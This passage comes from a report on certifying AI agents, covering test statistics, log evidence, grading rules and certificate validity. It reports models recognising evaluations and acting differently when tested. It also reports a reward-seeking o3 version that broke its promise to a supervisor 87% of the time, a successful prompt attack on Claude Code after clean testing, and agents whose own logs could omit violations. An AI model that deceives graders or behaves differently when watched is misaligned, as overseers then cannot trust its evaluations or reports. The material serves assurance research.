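| 30,000 | 0.01% | 4 |
| 300,000 | 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000 | 0.4 |

Whether 40 failures are acceptable depends on what goes wrong. Forty wrong refunds would cost at most $8,000, but 40 emails that disclosed a customer's address to a stranger could be far more serious. To support a rate of 1 in 100,000 for those emails, the retailer would need about 300,000 tests without a failure.

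Relying on the email tool's block on addresses that aren't on the order would take less work, because the assessor could read the rule and try a few dozen ways to get round it. Thousands of tests are most useful for decisions that the model must make because no software rule can, such as whether a photo shows a broken lamp.

The retailer's own tests found two mistakes in 2,000 requests, a failure rate of 0.1%. The 95% upper bound is about 0.3%, or roughly 125 mistakes a month. Even that rate meets the scope statement's requirement that at least 99.5% of sampled decisions be correct.

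However, the rule doesn't specify how many decisions to sample. If the assessor sampled 200 and found one mistake, the agent would score exactly 99.5% and pass. But its true failure rate could be as high as 2.4%, which means more than 900 mistakes a month. The scheme owner should either fix the sample size or require the upper bound on the failure rate to be below 0.5%. The second option would require sampling about 600 decisions, even if the assessor found no mistakes.

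All of these figures are reliable only if the tests have the same mix of requests as real use. If one real customer in ten sends a blurred photo and no test customer does, the bound doesn't cover the agent's mistakes with blurred photos.

### When the tests resemble one another

Testers often write a few basic prompts and produce many variations of each. If the agent resists one email claiming "the manager has approved this", it will probably resist the same email with a different manager's name, so the second test adds little information.

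A formula from survey statistics gives a rough correction:

effective number of tests = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

Here *n* is the number of tests, *m* is the number in each family of similar tests, and *ρ* is the correlation between results within a family. If the correlation is 0, the result of one test doesn't help predict the others in its family. If it is 1, the tests in a family either all pass or all fail.

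For 3,000 prompts in 30 families of 100, with a correlation of 0.5 within each family, the effective sample size is 3,000 / (1 + 99 × 0.5), or about 59. The upper bound is then close to 5%.

| How the 3,000 prompts are arranged | Correlation within a family | Worth about | Upper bound | Average monthly failures at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 unrelated prompts | None | 3,000 tests | 0.1% | 40 |
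| 300 families of 10 | 0.5 | 545 tests | 0.55% | 220 |
| 30 families of 100 | 0.1 | 275 tests | 1.1% | 440 |
| 30 families of 100 | 0.5 | 59 tests | 5% | 2,000 |

The number of families matters much more than the number of prompts. With 30 families and a correlation of 0.5 between results in the same family, the tests could never provide more evidence than about 60 independent ones, even if the testers wrote a million variations.

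This is only an approximation, which assumes families of equal size with the same correlation in each. The assessor also cannot measure the correlation from a clean result, because every test has the same outcome. The assessor has to estimate it from an earlier version of the agent that did fail, or show the bound for several values of the correlation.

### Attackers who adapt

No bound of this kind covers an attacker who adapts. The calculation assumes that future requests will resemble the tests, but an attacker searches for a request that works and then repeats it.

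*The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a test that Anthropic commissioned of its coding agent, Claude Code. The test ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and no attack succeeded. An independent researcher's targeted attack later worked roughly 60 to 80% of the time on a small sample. If all 720 test runs were independent, the upper bound on the attack success rate would be 0.4%. If the ten runs of each scenario always had the same result, it would be 4%. A buyer could not have used either figure to estimate the risk from an attack that wasn't among the scenarios.

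The AI Security Institute made about 1.8 million attempts to break the safeguards of 22 models, according to Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute*. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, or about 3.4%, and no model resisted every attempt. At that rate, an attacker who made 20 independent attempts would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once.

An adversarial test result is easier to interpret when it describes the testers' effort. "Two experienced testers, who had the agent's instructions, spent ten days and could not send money to another card" is more informative than "0% of attacks succeeded". From the first description, a reader can judge whether a real thief would have more time or skill than the testers.

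### BlackLine's zero critical findings

BlackLine sells accounting software to large companies. Its AIUC-1 certification, which Bramwell reported in November 2026, involved nearly 3,000 adversarial evaluations and produced no critical findings.

This result does not show that the failure rate is below 0.1%. That would require 3,000 independent tests that resembled real use, but these tests were attacks, and many may have been variations on one another. Even then, zero critical findings would bound only the rate of critical failures.

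The word "critical" leaves open how many less serious failures there were.

Example (invented):

A rating scheme counts a finding as critical only if it could cost more than $10,000. In 3,000 tests, a refund agent sends 12 customers' addresses to strangers and pays 40 refunds it shouldn't. None of these failures costs more than $200, so the report shows zero critical findings.

To interpret the BlackLine result, a reader would need to know:

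- the definition of "critical", who applied it, and the number of findings at each lower severity
- which agents, tools and model versions the testers attacked
- how many distinct kinds of attack they used, and how often they repeated each one
- how much time and information they had, and whether they could change their approach after a failure
- whether the zero describes the first round of tests or the position after repairs

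The last item could change what the result means. Sensiba, which audits for AIUC-1, describes a process in which companies fix the weaknesses found in testing before they receive the certificate. That is good for customers, but "zero critical findings" could then mean that the testers found ten and the company fixed them all. If the testers only repeat the same prompts in a second round, they can't tell whether the company removed the underlying weakness or just blocked those prompts. The second round should include new attacks of the same kind.

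Customers may be able to get some of these details. According to myctrl.tools, AIUC-1 requires a report on tool-call tests that covers the risks tested, the method, the findings and the time taken to fix them. Zeltser suggests also asking for the latest quarterly results.

Readers should be equally careful about the failure rates that AIUC cites for unverified agents. Comparing them with BlackLine's rate of zero would be fair only if all the agents had faced the same attacks under the same definition of failure. Otherwise, the certified agent may have faced easier attacks or been judged by a narrower definition.

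A percentage also needs a simple baseline, because a fraud filter could catch 100% of attacks by blocking every customer. Zhao examined software rules that flag agents with more permissions than they need. On a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both misses and false alarms, the rules scored 0.654 overall, while flagging every agent would score 0.601. On two of the six data sources, flagging every agent scored slightly better than the rules.

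### Why behaviour in use may differ

Real work includes situations that the test left out. Kadu and colleagues studied what happens when information changes while an agent is using it. In one task, the agent had to book a clinic appointment, and the software changed the clinic's location after the agent had seen it. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 0 of 16 attempts when the confirmation page gave no further information. A reminder to check the original record raised this to 2 of 16, and showing the new location raised it to 15 of 16.

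In a second task, the limit on an insurance payment changed before the agent approved a claim. This time Opus 5 rechecked the limit without being prompted and succeeded in all ten attempts. The samples are small and the workplace was simulated, but the same model performed very differently on two office tasks that both depended on noticing a change. The refund agent could also miss a change if a courier found a lost parcel while the agent was preparing the refund. A test with fixed delivery records would not reveal that problem.

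Hsu and colleagues propose that evaluators report, with each result, how closely the test matched the real deployment in its tools, data, permissions and response times, along with any known differences. This helps readers see where the uncertainty comes from, though it doesn't remove it.

Models can also often recognise a test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to classify records of conversations and coding sessions as tests or real use. All the models did much better than chance, and the newest model in each commercial family did best. A model that recognises a test might behave well because it is being tested, or badly because its simulated actions have no consequences. Either way, the result would be a poor guide to its behaviour with customers.

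Li and colleagues didn't measure whether models that recognise a test when asked also act on that knowledge. *SayDo* (2026), a safety benchmark that includes the control of simulated robots, offers mixed evidence. The models' written reasoning suggested that they suspected a test in a minority of hazardous tasks. Three models with downloadable weights acted unsafely less often in those cases. But suspicion had no consistent effect on the outcome, and one model carried out an unsafe action after noting that it was probably in a test.

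An assessor can't rule out that an agent knew it was being evaluated just by searching its reasoning for words such as "test". *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) points out that a model may recognise an evaluation without writing that it has.

Training may also teach a model to please whatever grades its work. This is hard to detect, because a model that follows the grader and one that follows its developers behave identically whenever the grader and developers agree. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, found a way to tell such models apart. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run that included no safety training, and trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task and that OpenAI's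 leadership prefers honesty, while the other learned the reverse.

In one experiment, each copy had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but could finish its task only by using that tool. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), the full paper, gives the share of cases in which the model broke its promise:

| Version of the model | When it believed the grader rewards finishing | When it believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
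|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version kept its promise 91% of the time when it had learned that honesty would score well. An assessor who saw only that result would have considered it fairly honest. Højmark and colleagues conclude that a good score on such an evaluation may no longer distinguish a well-behaved model from one that will behave badly when nobody is grading it.

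These percentages don't apply to the released o3, which had safety training, and they don't apply directly to any current product. The retailer's assessor also can't repeat the experiment, because it requires retraining the model. In practice, the assessor can compare the test results with real use.

Example (invented):

The refund agent gets 2 of 2,000 test requests wrong. The assessor then chooses 2,000 of its October decisions at random and has experienced employees check them against the photos, delivery records and refund policy. They find 14 mistakes.

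Chance alone would rarely produce such a large gap. The tests may have been too easy, or the model may have recognised that it was being tested. Either way, the test score is too favourable. The October sample suggests a failure rate of 0.7%, or 280 mistakes a month, so the agent misses the 99.5% standard. The true failure rate may be even higher, because employees can't always tell when a customer lied.

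### Deciding a claim from records

Records of real use avoid the problem of artificial tests, but they can be incomplete or wrong. Zhao's external-email case, which uses records invented for teaching, shows how to judge them. The March claim is that every email the document agent sent outside the firm with an attachment complied with the approval policy.

The records can support the claim, contradict it or leave it undecidable. Zhao works through five states of the evidence:

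| State of the evidence | What the auditor finds | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A. Settings only | The agent may email any address, and the settings include an approval step | The March claim is undecidable, because settings don't show what the agent sent |
| B. Three matching records | The agent's log, the authorisation server and the mail gateway agree on the recipient and attachment, and the server shows a person's approval | This email complied, but the March claim still needs evidence about all the others |
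| C. A confirmation without an approval | Someone clicked to confirm in the agent's chat window, but the server's complete log contains no approval | This email broke the policy, so the March claim is contradicted |
| D. A lost log | The agent's log names no approval, and the firm lost the server's log for that hour | Undecidable for this email |
| E. An extra email | The agent's signed log contains three emails, but the gateway shows four from the agent's account | Undecidable for the fourth email |

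State B shows how much evidence a single email can require. The server recorded the approval four seconds before delivery, and the gateway calculated a digital fingerprint of the attachment, which matched that of the approved file. Three systems wrote these records, so a fault in the agent's log alone could not have produced the match.

States C and D look similar because neither email has a recorded approval. But in C the server's log is complete, so a missing entry means that nobody gave the approval. In D the approval may have been in the lost log, so reporting a violation would be a mistake. The auditor should still report the loss of the log as a record-keeping failure.

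State E could arise because the agent sent the fourth email by a route that its log doesn't cover, because the log lost the entry, or because a person used the same account. The firm could settle such cases in future by having the gateway record which program sent each email.

### Three conditions on records

Zhao argues that agents make three conditions especially important, because an agent often writes its own log and records its own approvals.

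The first condition for supporting a claim is independent coverage, which means having evidence that would reveal any violation the agent's log omitted, such as the log of a gateway that every email must pass through. If the agent sent an unapproved email in March and left it out of its own log, that log could be identical to one from a March in which every email was approved. An auditor who sees only the agent's log can't tell these cases apart, so no sound rule could treat the claim that every email was approved as supported.

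The second condition ties the authorisation to the details of the action. If the policy requires a person to approve a recipient and an attachment, the record must show that they approved both. A general "yes" in a chat window could have referred to a different recipient or file. One approval can cover a batch of documents, provided it lists them. Even a perfect record can't show that the person understood what they approved.

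The third condition is that the record must be complete as well as unaltered. Companies often offer signed logs in which each entry contains a fingerprint of the previous one, so that later changes are detectable if an outside party holds a copy of the fingerprint. But the fingerprints can't reveal an event that was never logged. Zhao cites an experiment in which Dai and colleagues planted 28 omissions and false entries. Chained fingerprints on the log kept by the agent's own software detected none of them, while a log kept outside that software revealed all 28.

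These conditions make it harder to support a claim than to contradict one. Zhao's proofs also assume that the independent systems keep accurate records that the audited firm can't alter. If the retailer's IT team could edit both the agent's log and the supposedly independent one, matching entries would be much weaker evidence.

The refund agent's assessor can apply the same method to October's payments.

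Example (invented):

The agent's log contains 10,000 refunds and the payment processor's log contains 10,004. The assessor matches 9,999 of them.

| Mismatch | Possible explanations | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| One refund appears only in the agent's log | The payment failed, or the agent recorded a refund that never happened | Look for a rejected payment in the processor's records |
| Five refunds appear only in the processor's log | The agent's log is incomplete, or someone else used its account | Find out which program sent each payment |

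The records can still support the claim that no order was refunded more than $200. The processor's log gives the order and amount of every refund, so the assessor can check all 10,004 without relying on the agent's log. The assessor cannot confirm or refute the claim that an employee decided every unclear request, because only the agent's log shows which requests were unclear, and at least five refunds are missing from it. For November, the retailer could have its support system record every request and handover separately from the agent's log.

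## Combining the findings into one level

After testing, the assessor has dozens of separate results and usually has to combine them into one grade. Two assessors with identical results can issue very different grades if they use different rules, because some rules let a strong result make up for a weak one.

### Four rules and one broken spending limit

Example (invented):

The assessor marks the refund agent out of 100 in six domains. It gets 90 in each of refund decisions, customer privacy, resistance to hidden instructions, handovers to employees and record-keeping. It gets 20 for its spending limit, because the payment system blocks a single $250 refund but lets the agent pay $200 on the same order repeatedly.

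| Rule | Result | Can a strength offset a weakness? |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted average, with equal weights | 78 | Yes, in full |
| Lowest score | 20 | No |
| Floors plus average | No level, because the spending limit fails its floor | Only between domains that pass their floors |
| Published profile with no total | 90, 90, 90, 90, 90, 20 | The reader decides |

The average score of 78 would mislead a buyer most. A customer who talked this agent into repeating a refund could collect thousands of dollars on one order, yet 78 looks like the grade of a fairly good agent. Even if the agent had no spending limit and scored 0 for it, its average would still be 75.

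Giving the limit more weight doesn't help much. If its weight is *w* and the other five domains share the rest, the average is

90(1 − *w*) + 20*w* = 90 − 70*w*

To bring the average below 50, the scheme owner would have to give the limit more than 57% of the total weight, and the other five domains would then hardly matter. The average also depends on how many domains the scheme has. If the scheme owner added four more domains in which the agent scored 90, the agent's average would rise to 83 without any change to the agent.

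Some schemes might instead use a geometric mean, which multiplies the six marks and takes the sixth root. This penalises uneven results, and a mark of 0 in any domain makes the grade 0. For these marks it gives 70, which still looks respectable.

Reporting only the lowest score shows the buyer the agent's weakest domain but leaves out the other five scores. An agent that scored 20 in all six domains would get the same grade. A buyer who wanted the agent only to draft refunds for an employee to pay might reject it because of a limit the agent would never use.

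The right rule depends on whether one control makes up for another. Good handovers can partly compensate for weaker refund decisions because employees will catch some of the mistakes, so averaging those two findings is reasonable. Good record-keeping doesn't stop a payment, so it shouldn't offset a missing payment limit.

### A rule in which the weakest stage decides

*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scheme in which strong ratings cannot offset weak ones. It applies to AI systems in general and covers five stages, from the decision to build a system to monitoring it in use. The assessor interviews the people involved, collects data, code and documents, and rates 41 items. Each item gets one rating for the process the team followed and another for the outcome, on a scale of Lagging, Basic, Intermediate and Industry-Leading.

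The assessor then turns the ratings within each stage into a stage rating:

| What the assessor finds in the stage | Stage rating | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of access prevented a rating on at least one item | 1 | Inadequate access |
| At least one item is Lagging | 2 | Below baseline industry expectations |
| The lowest item is Basic | 3 | Meets the baseline, without evidence of best practice |
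| Every item is Intermediate or better | 4 | Meets best practice |

The system's overall rating is its lowest stage rating. If the retailer had no plan for responding when the refund agent caused harm, the last stage would get a 2, and so would the agent.

However, Kim and colleagues give all items equal weight. The agent would also get a 2 if the plan were excellent but the retailer had kept no accessible record of how it deployed the agent. In effect, the scheme sets a minimum for all 82 ratings, including those for paperwork.

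This also makes the grade sensitive to the assessor's errors. Suppose an assessor wrongly marks a sound item as Lagging 1% of the time, and the errors are independent. The chance of at least one such error in 82 ratings is 1 − 0.99⁸², or about 56%, so a system with nothing wrong would be held to a 2 more often than not. Readers could spot such an error only in the full report, which lists the rating for every item and recommends steps to reach the next rating.

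### How the prototype was tested

Two of the researchers tried the framework on two real systems. One tagged business documents at a large private firm, which had already shut it down. The other, still in testing, was meant to help a public agency allocate housing assistance. The researchers interviewed four people about the first system and seven about the second, and revised their questions and ratings between the two assessments.

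The interviews uncovered problems that a test of the model would have missed. Managers had pushed for the tagging tool partly to show that the business was doing something with AI, despite little evidence that it was feasible. Nobody had properly consulted the intended users, and one designer described the result as "building something that no one was asking for". At the housing agency, an employee who used the tool wanted to know how it affected people, but had no way to find out.

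The researchers also presented the framework to six experts in AI assurance, auditing or governance. Most found it comprehensive and thought practitioners could learn it easily. One considered it too high-level, and another couldn't imagine any organisation they had worked with agreeing to outside assurance.

This is encouraging evidence for the interviews but much weaker evidence for the ratings. The experts judged the framework from a short presentation, and Kim and colleagues didn't collect the data, performance results or documents that the outcome ratings depend on. On a strict reading of their own rule, both systems would have received a 1 for inadequate access. They describe the trial as exploratory and call for long-term studies that compare teams with and without the framework.

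### When "unknown" ranks below "bad"

Using a single scale loses information because a rating of 1 means that the assessor couldn't find out, while ratings of 2 to 4 describe what the assessor found.

Example (invented):

| Agent | What the assessor finds | Overall rating |
|---|---|---|
| A | Excellent on every item the assessor could rate, but the model's supplier won't disclose its training data | 1 |
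| B | Full access, and nobody can stop the agent | 2 |
| C | The supplier won't disclose its training data, and nobody can stop the agent | 1 |

A buyer who compared the numbers would choose Agent B, which is known to be dangerous, over Agent A. The buyer also couldn't tell A from C, because the missing data hides the lack of a stop.

Agents such as the retailer's would often have this problem, because the retailer can't give its assessor access to the model supplier's data or training. Some of the experts suggested skipping or replacing certain stages when a company uses a third party's model, which would help.

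A low rating for lack of access discourages a company from keeping the assessor away from its weakest control. But a scheme can remove the incentive to do this without treating missing evidence as a failure, by refusing to issue a level and stating why. Agent C's report would then read "No level issued. Failed: emergency stop. Not assessed: training data." Similarly, financial auditors give an adverse opinion when the accounts are materially and pervasively wrong, and a disclaimer of opinion when they couldn't get enough evidence to judge.

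### Floors as a condition for issue

The retailer's scheme issues no level if a control falls below its floor. Hsu and colleagues apply the same rule to their profiles, so that good average performance can't hide a critical failure. The institution sets the floors before the tests begin, so nobody can lower one after seeing the results.

They write the issued profile of a deployment D as

P(D) = {S(D), E, F, V, I}

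S(D) is the scope, E is the evidence and its source, F is the list of floors with the result for each, V is the period and conditions of validity, and I identifies the issuer, the subject and the method. The paper calls this a structured claim, "not a scalar score", and keeps measures such as task success, rule compliance and recovery separate instead of adding them up.

Their examples show how much a floor's strictness depends on its wording. For an agent that reviews alerts about financial crime, one floor is that it never invents a fact in a written narrative. Another is that it never attempts to close a case, file a report or contact a customer, so it fails even if software blocks the attempt. The refund agent's floors are more lenient because they require only that the payment system stop a refund above the limit. An agent that tried to overpay 50 times and was blocked each time would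 pass the retailer's floor but fail one that, like theirs, prohibits attempts.

The stricter wording suits actions the agent should never consider, or controls that might sometimes fail. It would be less useful for a spending limit, since a model might propose a $210 refund just because it misread the price. For the refund agent, the scheme could report blocked attempts as near misses instead.

Hsu and colleagues do calculate one summary, but it grades the strength of the evidence and not the agent's performance. An institution may have stronger evidence about some parts of its claim than others, so each of the four parts gets its own level, and the headline is the lowest:

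L(headline) = min{L(T), L(O), L(A), L(C)}

Suppose an independent assessor has verified the refund agent's permitted actions and controls, the retailer has tested its autonomy, and only documents support its operating domain. The four levels are 3, 3, 2 and 1, so the headline is Level 1. Taking the minimum makes sense here because the claim is true only if all four parts are. The profile still shows all four levels, so an insurer that cares mainly about the controls can see that an independent assessor verified them.

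### Reporting claim by claim

A scheme can also omit a total score. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) does not calculate one in its Cyber Resilience Testing, which examines whether a connected product can resist attack. The NCSC's *Product Cyber Resilience Testing (CRT) Assurance Principles and Claims* (2025) divides 18 principles into claims that an assessor can check. For example, the principle that only authorised users can access a product's data includes a claim that privileged users need more than one form of authentication.

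For each claim, the assessor reviews the vendor's evidence and records one of four findings: met, unmet, in doubt or resting on an assumption. If a claim isn't fully met, the assessor works out the consequence for the principle behind it, usually expressed as a risk. Duncan A explained for the agency in *Making Principles Based Assurance a reality* that the result is a statement of risk instead of compliance, and that users have to manage any risks the product hasn't been shown to manage.

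FIOR's gateway for AI agents went through this process. Of the 72 claims, none was unmet and one, about accessibility, was in doubt. According to Biometric Update, no finding rested on an assumption. The assessors weren't satisfied that FIOR had shown disabled people could securely install, use and maintain the product, and they recommended further testing.

The gateway met 71 of 72 claims, which would give it a score of 98.6%. A product that failed only the claim about default passwords would get the same score, although most buyers would consider that failure much worse. But the accessibility finding could be decisive for an organisation whose administrator uses a screen reader. Buyers who see the individual findings can judge for themselves how much the unmet claim matters.

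The scheme has no certificate or minimum level because, according to BSI, the NCSC didn't want buyers to rely on a certificate that might not suit their own risks. For example, a transport company may care most about keeping services running, while a school may care more about confidentiality.

Detailed reporting also preserves facts that a grade would leave out. FIOR said that no information leaves the customer's systems, but the assessment report documents outgoing connections to a service that FIOR hosts, without specifying what data they carry. A buyer who saw only "none unmet" would have no reason to ask FIOR about those connections.

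If the scheme doesn't combine its findings into one level, people will make their own summary. "72 claims, none unmet" already works as a score, and it is easy to misunderstand. The assessment doesn't test whether all the gateway's security functions work or whether it stops every kind of harmful behaviour by an agent. A retailer that bought the gateway to enforce its refund limit would still need to test the limit.

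### Whether two assessors would agree

A grade is of little use if it depends on who happened to issue it. The best evidence on this comes from outside AI, in ratings of companies on environmental, social and governance (ESG) matters. Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022), in *Aggregate Confusion*, studied why six prominent agencies rate companies so differently. Berg and colleagues divided the disagreement into three sources:

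| Source | Share of the disagreement | How it could arise with the refund agent (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement: raters assess the same thing in different ways | 56% | One assessor uses test requests, and another checks October's refunds |
| Scope: raters assess different things | 38% | One assessor includes fraud, and another doesn't |
| Weight: raters value the same things differently | 6% | One assessor counts privacy twice as heavily as another does |

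If ratings of agents disagree for the same reasons as ESG ratings, a scheme owner who standardised only the formula would leave most of the disagreement in place, and standardising the tests and the scope would remove far more of it. The proportions may well differ for agents, though, because each ESG agency designs its own method, whereas assessors under a scheme such as AIUC-1 work from one standard.

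The study also found a rater effect, in which an agency's overall view of a company influenced its marks in particular categories. An assessor impressed by the refund agent's polite emails might judge its record-keeping too generously. To reduce this effect, the scheme could have different people mark different domains and submit their marks before seeing anyone else's.

Some disagreement may be permanent. In a later article with the same title, Berg (2025) argues that ESG ratings will continue to diverge because, unlike credit ratings, they have no single measurable outcome. "Safe enough to deploy" has no such outcome either, although narrower claims can be measured, such as claims about the share of refunds that were correct.

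There is very little direct evidence about AI assessors. Three of the six experts Kim and colleagues interviewed thought that errors could come from assessors' skills, inconsistent judgements or not knowing beforehand what information they needed. One warned that the consequences could be "quite severe" for a high-risk system. Hsu and colleagues list agreement between reviewers as an open question and plan to start by having different people classify the same example deployments.

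Schemes that already collect two opinions could publish how often they match. Under GovAssure, for example, British government departments assess the cyber security of their own critical systems, and an independent reviewer then checks the result. The UK government's sample *Independent Assurance Review Report* (2026) sets out the reviewer's findings on one such self-assessment. Comparing a department's answers with its reviewer's would show which questions people interpret differently, although it isn't the same as comparing two independent assessors.

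The percentage of matching grades can be deceptive when most agents pass. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Example (invented):

Two assessors examine the same 100 agents, and each passes 90. They both pass 82 agents and both fail two, so they agree on 84%. If they had issued their 90 passes at random, they would have agreed on about 82%.

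Kappa is (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.11, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Although the assessors agreed on 84 agents, each passed eight of the ten that the other failed. A vendor whose bad agent failed with one assessor would have a good chance of passing with the other.

### Aiming at the pass mark

Any published threshold gives vendors a reason to do whatever raises the score most cheaply. With a simple average, the retailer would gain as much by raising two domain scores from 90 to 100 as by raising its spending-limit score from 20 to 40. Improving emails and records may cost less than changing the payment system, so the retailer could raise its grade without fixing the dangerous fault. With a geometric mean, raising the spending-limit score to 40 would bring the grade from 70 to 79, while raising one of the other scores to 100 would bring it only to 71.

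Retesting also raises a borderline agent's chance of passing. If the agent has a 30% chance of passing on each attempt and the vendor may try three times, its chance of passing at least once is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. The scheme should therefore publish the number of attempts, and either count all the results or require evidence of what the vendor changed between attempts.

Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) argue against standardising ESG ratings because they think a standard rating would fix an imperfect measure in place, make it easy for firms to manipulate and discourage research into better ones. A certification scheme needs a standard, but its owner can change the test scenarios often and keep some of them secret. Brundage and colleagues likewise want auditors to protect their criteria against gaming and to adjust the scope when new issues emerge.

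Aiming at the test does no harm if passing it requires a real improvement. A retailer that changes its payment system to block every attempt to exceed $200 has fixed the problem, even if it only wanted to pass. Floors on software limits are therefore fairly safe to publish. A company can much more easily earn marks for written policies without making customers any safer.

### What should accompany a single grade

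Apart from convenience, the best argument for a single grade is that somebody eventually has to combine the findings. A buyer who receives six marks must still decide whether to use the agent, and may give too much weight to whichever mark is easiest to understand. The assessor has seen the evidence and can apply a rule that the scheme owner chose before anyone knew the results. An imperfect grade can also be informative. Berg, Jay and colleagues found a useful signal in ESG agencies' scores, especially in relation to stock returns, despite much disagreement between the agencies.

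For agents, floors plus an average is the best of the four rules, provided the assessor publishes the separate results with the grade. The floors prevent the most dangerous kind of offsetting, and the average distinguishes between agents that pass them. Brundage and colleagues propose that every audit report state its scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. Hsu and colleagues would add the source of each finding, the result for each floor, and any open problems or risks that the institution has accepted.

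Suppose the retailer repairs the spending limit and the assessor tests it again. The certificate could include the following details.

Example (invented):

| Detail | Entry for the refund agent |
|---|---|
| Grade and rule | Pass, with an average of 90. Any failed floor would have blocked it |
| Floors | All six passed |
| Lowest domain | Handovers to employees, 84 |
| Source of the findings | The assessor measured five domains. The mark for handovers relies partly on the retailer's records |
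| Not assessed | Organised fraud across many accounts, and the model supplier's security |
| Attempts | Two. The spending limit failed the first time because it allowed repeated refunds |
| Open problems | Employees missed three of 20 planted errors |
| Accepted risks | Refunds continue for up to 15 minutes after an alert |

If the scheme published these details in a fixed, machine-readable format, buyers could automatically check them as well as the word "Pass". The retailer's insurer could accept only agents whose spending limit an assessor had measured, and have an underwriter review any agent with an accepted risk involving payments.

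## Setting the validity period and what ends it early

The retailer can change the refund agent a month after an assessor examines it, so the scheme owner has to decide how long buyers may rely on a certificate and which changes end it early.

### What the dates mean

An assessor's conclusion can cover a single date or a past period. A certificate usually adds a date in the future.

Example (invented):

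| Statement | What a buyer can conclude about tomorrow |
|---|---|
| "On 1 October 2026, the payment system blocked refunds above $200 per order" | Very little. An employee could have turned the block off on 2 October |
| "From 1 to 31 October 2026, no order received more than $200" | The limit held through a month of real work, so it will probably hold tomorrow if nobody changes anything |
| "Certified until 31 October 2027" | The scheme lets people rely on the earlier findings until then, provided nothing material changes |

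The expiry date adds no evidence about the agent, so a rating could become inaccurate before it expires. A car's brakes, for example, could fail two weeks after it passed its roadworthiness test. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion about an AI company can become misleading within days or weeks.

### Periods in use

According to Fin, an AIUC-1 certificate lasts 12 months, but only if the agent undergoes technical tests at least every three months. Certificates under ISO/IEC 42001 typically last three years, with a surveillance audit each year and a recertification audit at the end, according to Sprinto's *Certification Frequency*. Hsu and colleagues propose the shortest period, giving one month to each of their two worked examples, a coding agent and a financial-crime agent.

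The EU's AI Act allows much longer validity periods. According to the European Commission's *Article 44* page, a certificate can last up to five years for AI in products that EU safety law already covers and up to four years for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, and the assessor can extend it after a re-assessment. Few certificates will appear soon, because the amending regulation from the Council of the EU (2026) postponed the underlying requirements to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for the products. Of the listed uses, only biometric systems currently involve an outside assessor of this kind, so the refund agent would not get a certificate.

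The right period depends on how fast what is being rated changes. Brundage and colleagues would review slow-moving things, such as a company's governance and safety culture, once or twice a year. They would also review each new release and serious incident separately, and use software to monitor settings and behaviour continuously. On this view, three years may be reasonable for a company's management system if the annual audits are thorough, but it would be far too long for an agent whose instructions change every month.

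The retailer's assessor could use all three approaches. Once a year, the assessor would check who may raise the refund limit. A new model version would prompt new tests, and software would compare the live settings with the certificate every hour.

### Which changes matter

Hsu and colleagues want schemes to distinguish between changes that end a profile's validity, changes that call for a limited retest, and changes that leave the claim untouched. The changes that they say ordinarily void a profile include a new operating domain, a more consequential type of action, the removal of a critical control, new ways for agents to delegate to each other, and any change to the model or the software around it that could alter the behaviour the assessor tested. They have not settled which other changes need only a limited retest, so the retailer's scheme needs its own rule for that.

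Example (invented):

| What changes | Example | Effect on the certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Operating domain | The agent starts handling Canadian orders | Void |
| Tools | The agent gains a tool that issues vouchers | Void |
| Permissions | The agent's account can now pay new cards | Void |
| Critical control | Someone turns off the $200 block | Void |
| Model | The provider replaces version 4.1 with 4.2 | Void until the assessor retests refund decisions and resistance to attacks |
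| Instructions | The agent no longer has to ask for photos | Void until the assessor retests refund decisions |
| Data source | A second courier supplies delivery records | Retest claims about missing parcels |
| Lesser control | The filter for hidden instructions becomes less strict | Retest resistance to hidden instructions |
| Incident | The agent pays several false claims of the same kind | Retest that kind of claim. Void if a floor failed |
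| New attack | Researchers publish a new way to hide instructions | Test that attack |
| Appearance | The agent's emails carry a new logo | None |

The size of a change is a poor guide to its importance. Deleting one sentence about photos could cost the retailer more than rewriting the whole email template. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026) takes a better criterion from DO-330, the aviation standard for software tools that help certify aircraft software. A tool needs requalification if a change, however small, affects the relationship between its outputs and the certification objectives. For the refund agent, the assessor would ask whether the change could make any finding in the report untrue.

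Voiding a certificate doesn't always mean repeating the whole assessment. In an example from Hsu and colleagues, a vendor ships a new model for a bank's payments agent, and the bank suspends the profile until a retest. The refund agent's assessor could similarly keep much of the earlier evidence. A new model can't change the payment system's $200 block, so the assessor would confirm that the block is still on and spend the time on the model's decisions.

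The retailer has an incentive to call every change minor. The scheme owner should therefore list the minor changes in advance and treat any other change as material until the assessor decides otherwise. Some certifiers already make this decision themselves. Under AACI's *Changes that affect the certificate*, a healthcare organisation notifies AACI of changes during its three-year certificate, and AACI decides whether they need another audit.

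Shared platforms make sorting more urgent, because a material change to a platform voids the profile of every agent that relies on it. Hsu and colleagues would require the platform to record which components each agent uses. An update to one tool would then affect only the certificates of agents that depend on it.

### When the agent stays the same but attackers improve

A certificate can also become unreliable when the agent hasn't changed. *Certifying Ghosts* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) argues this about the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which requires a new assessment only after a "substantial modification" to a product. AI tools can now find flaws that nobody knew about when the assessor signed. The paper cites data on 3,549 pairs of software flaws and exploits, in which the median time to exploitation fell from 771 days in 2018 to zero in 2025.

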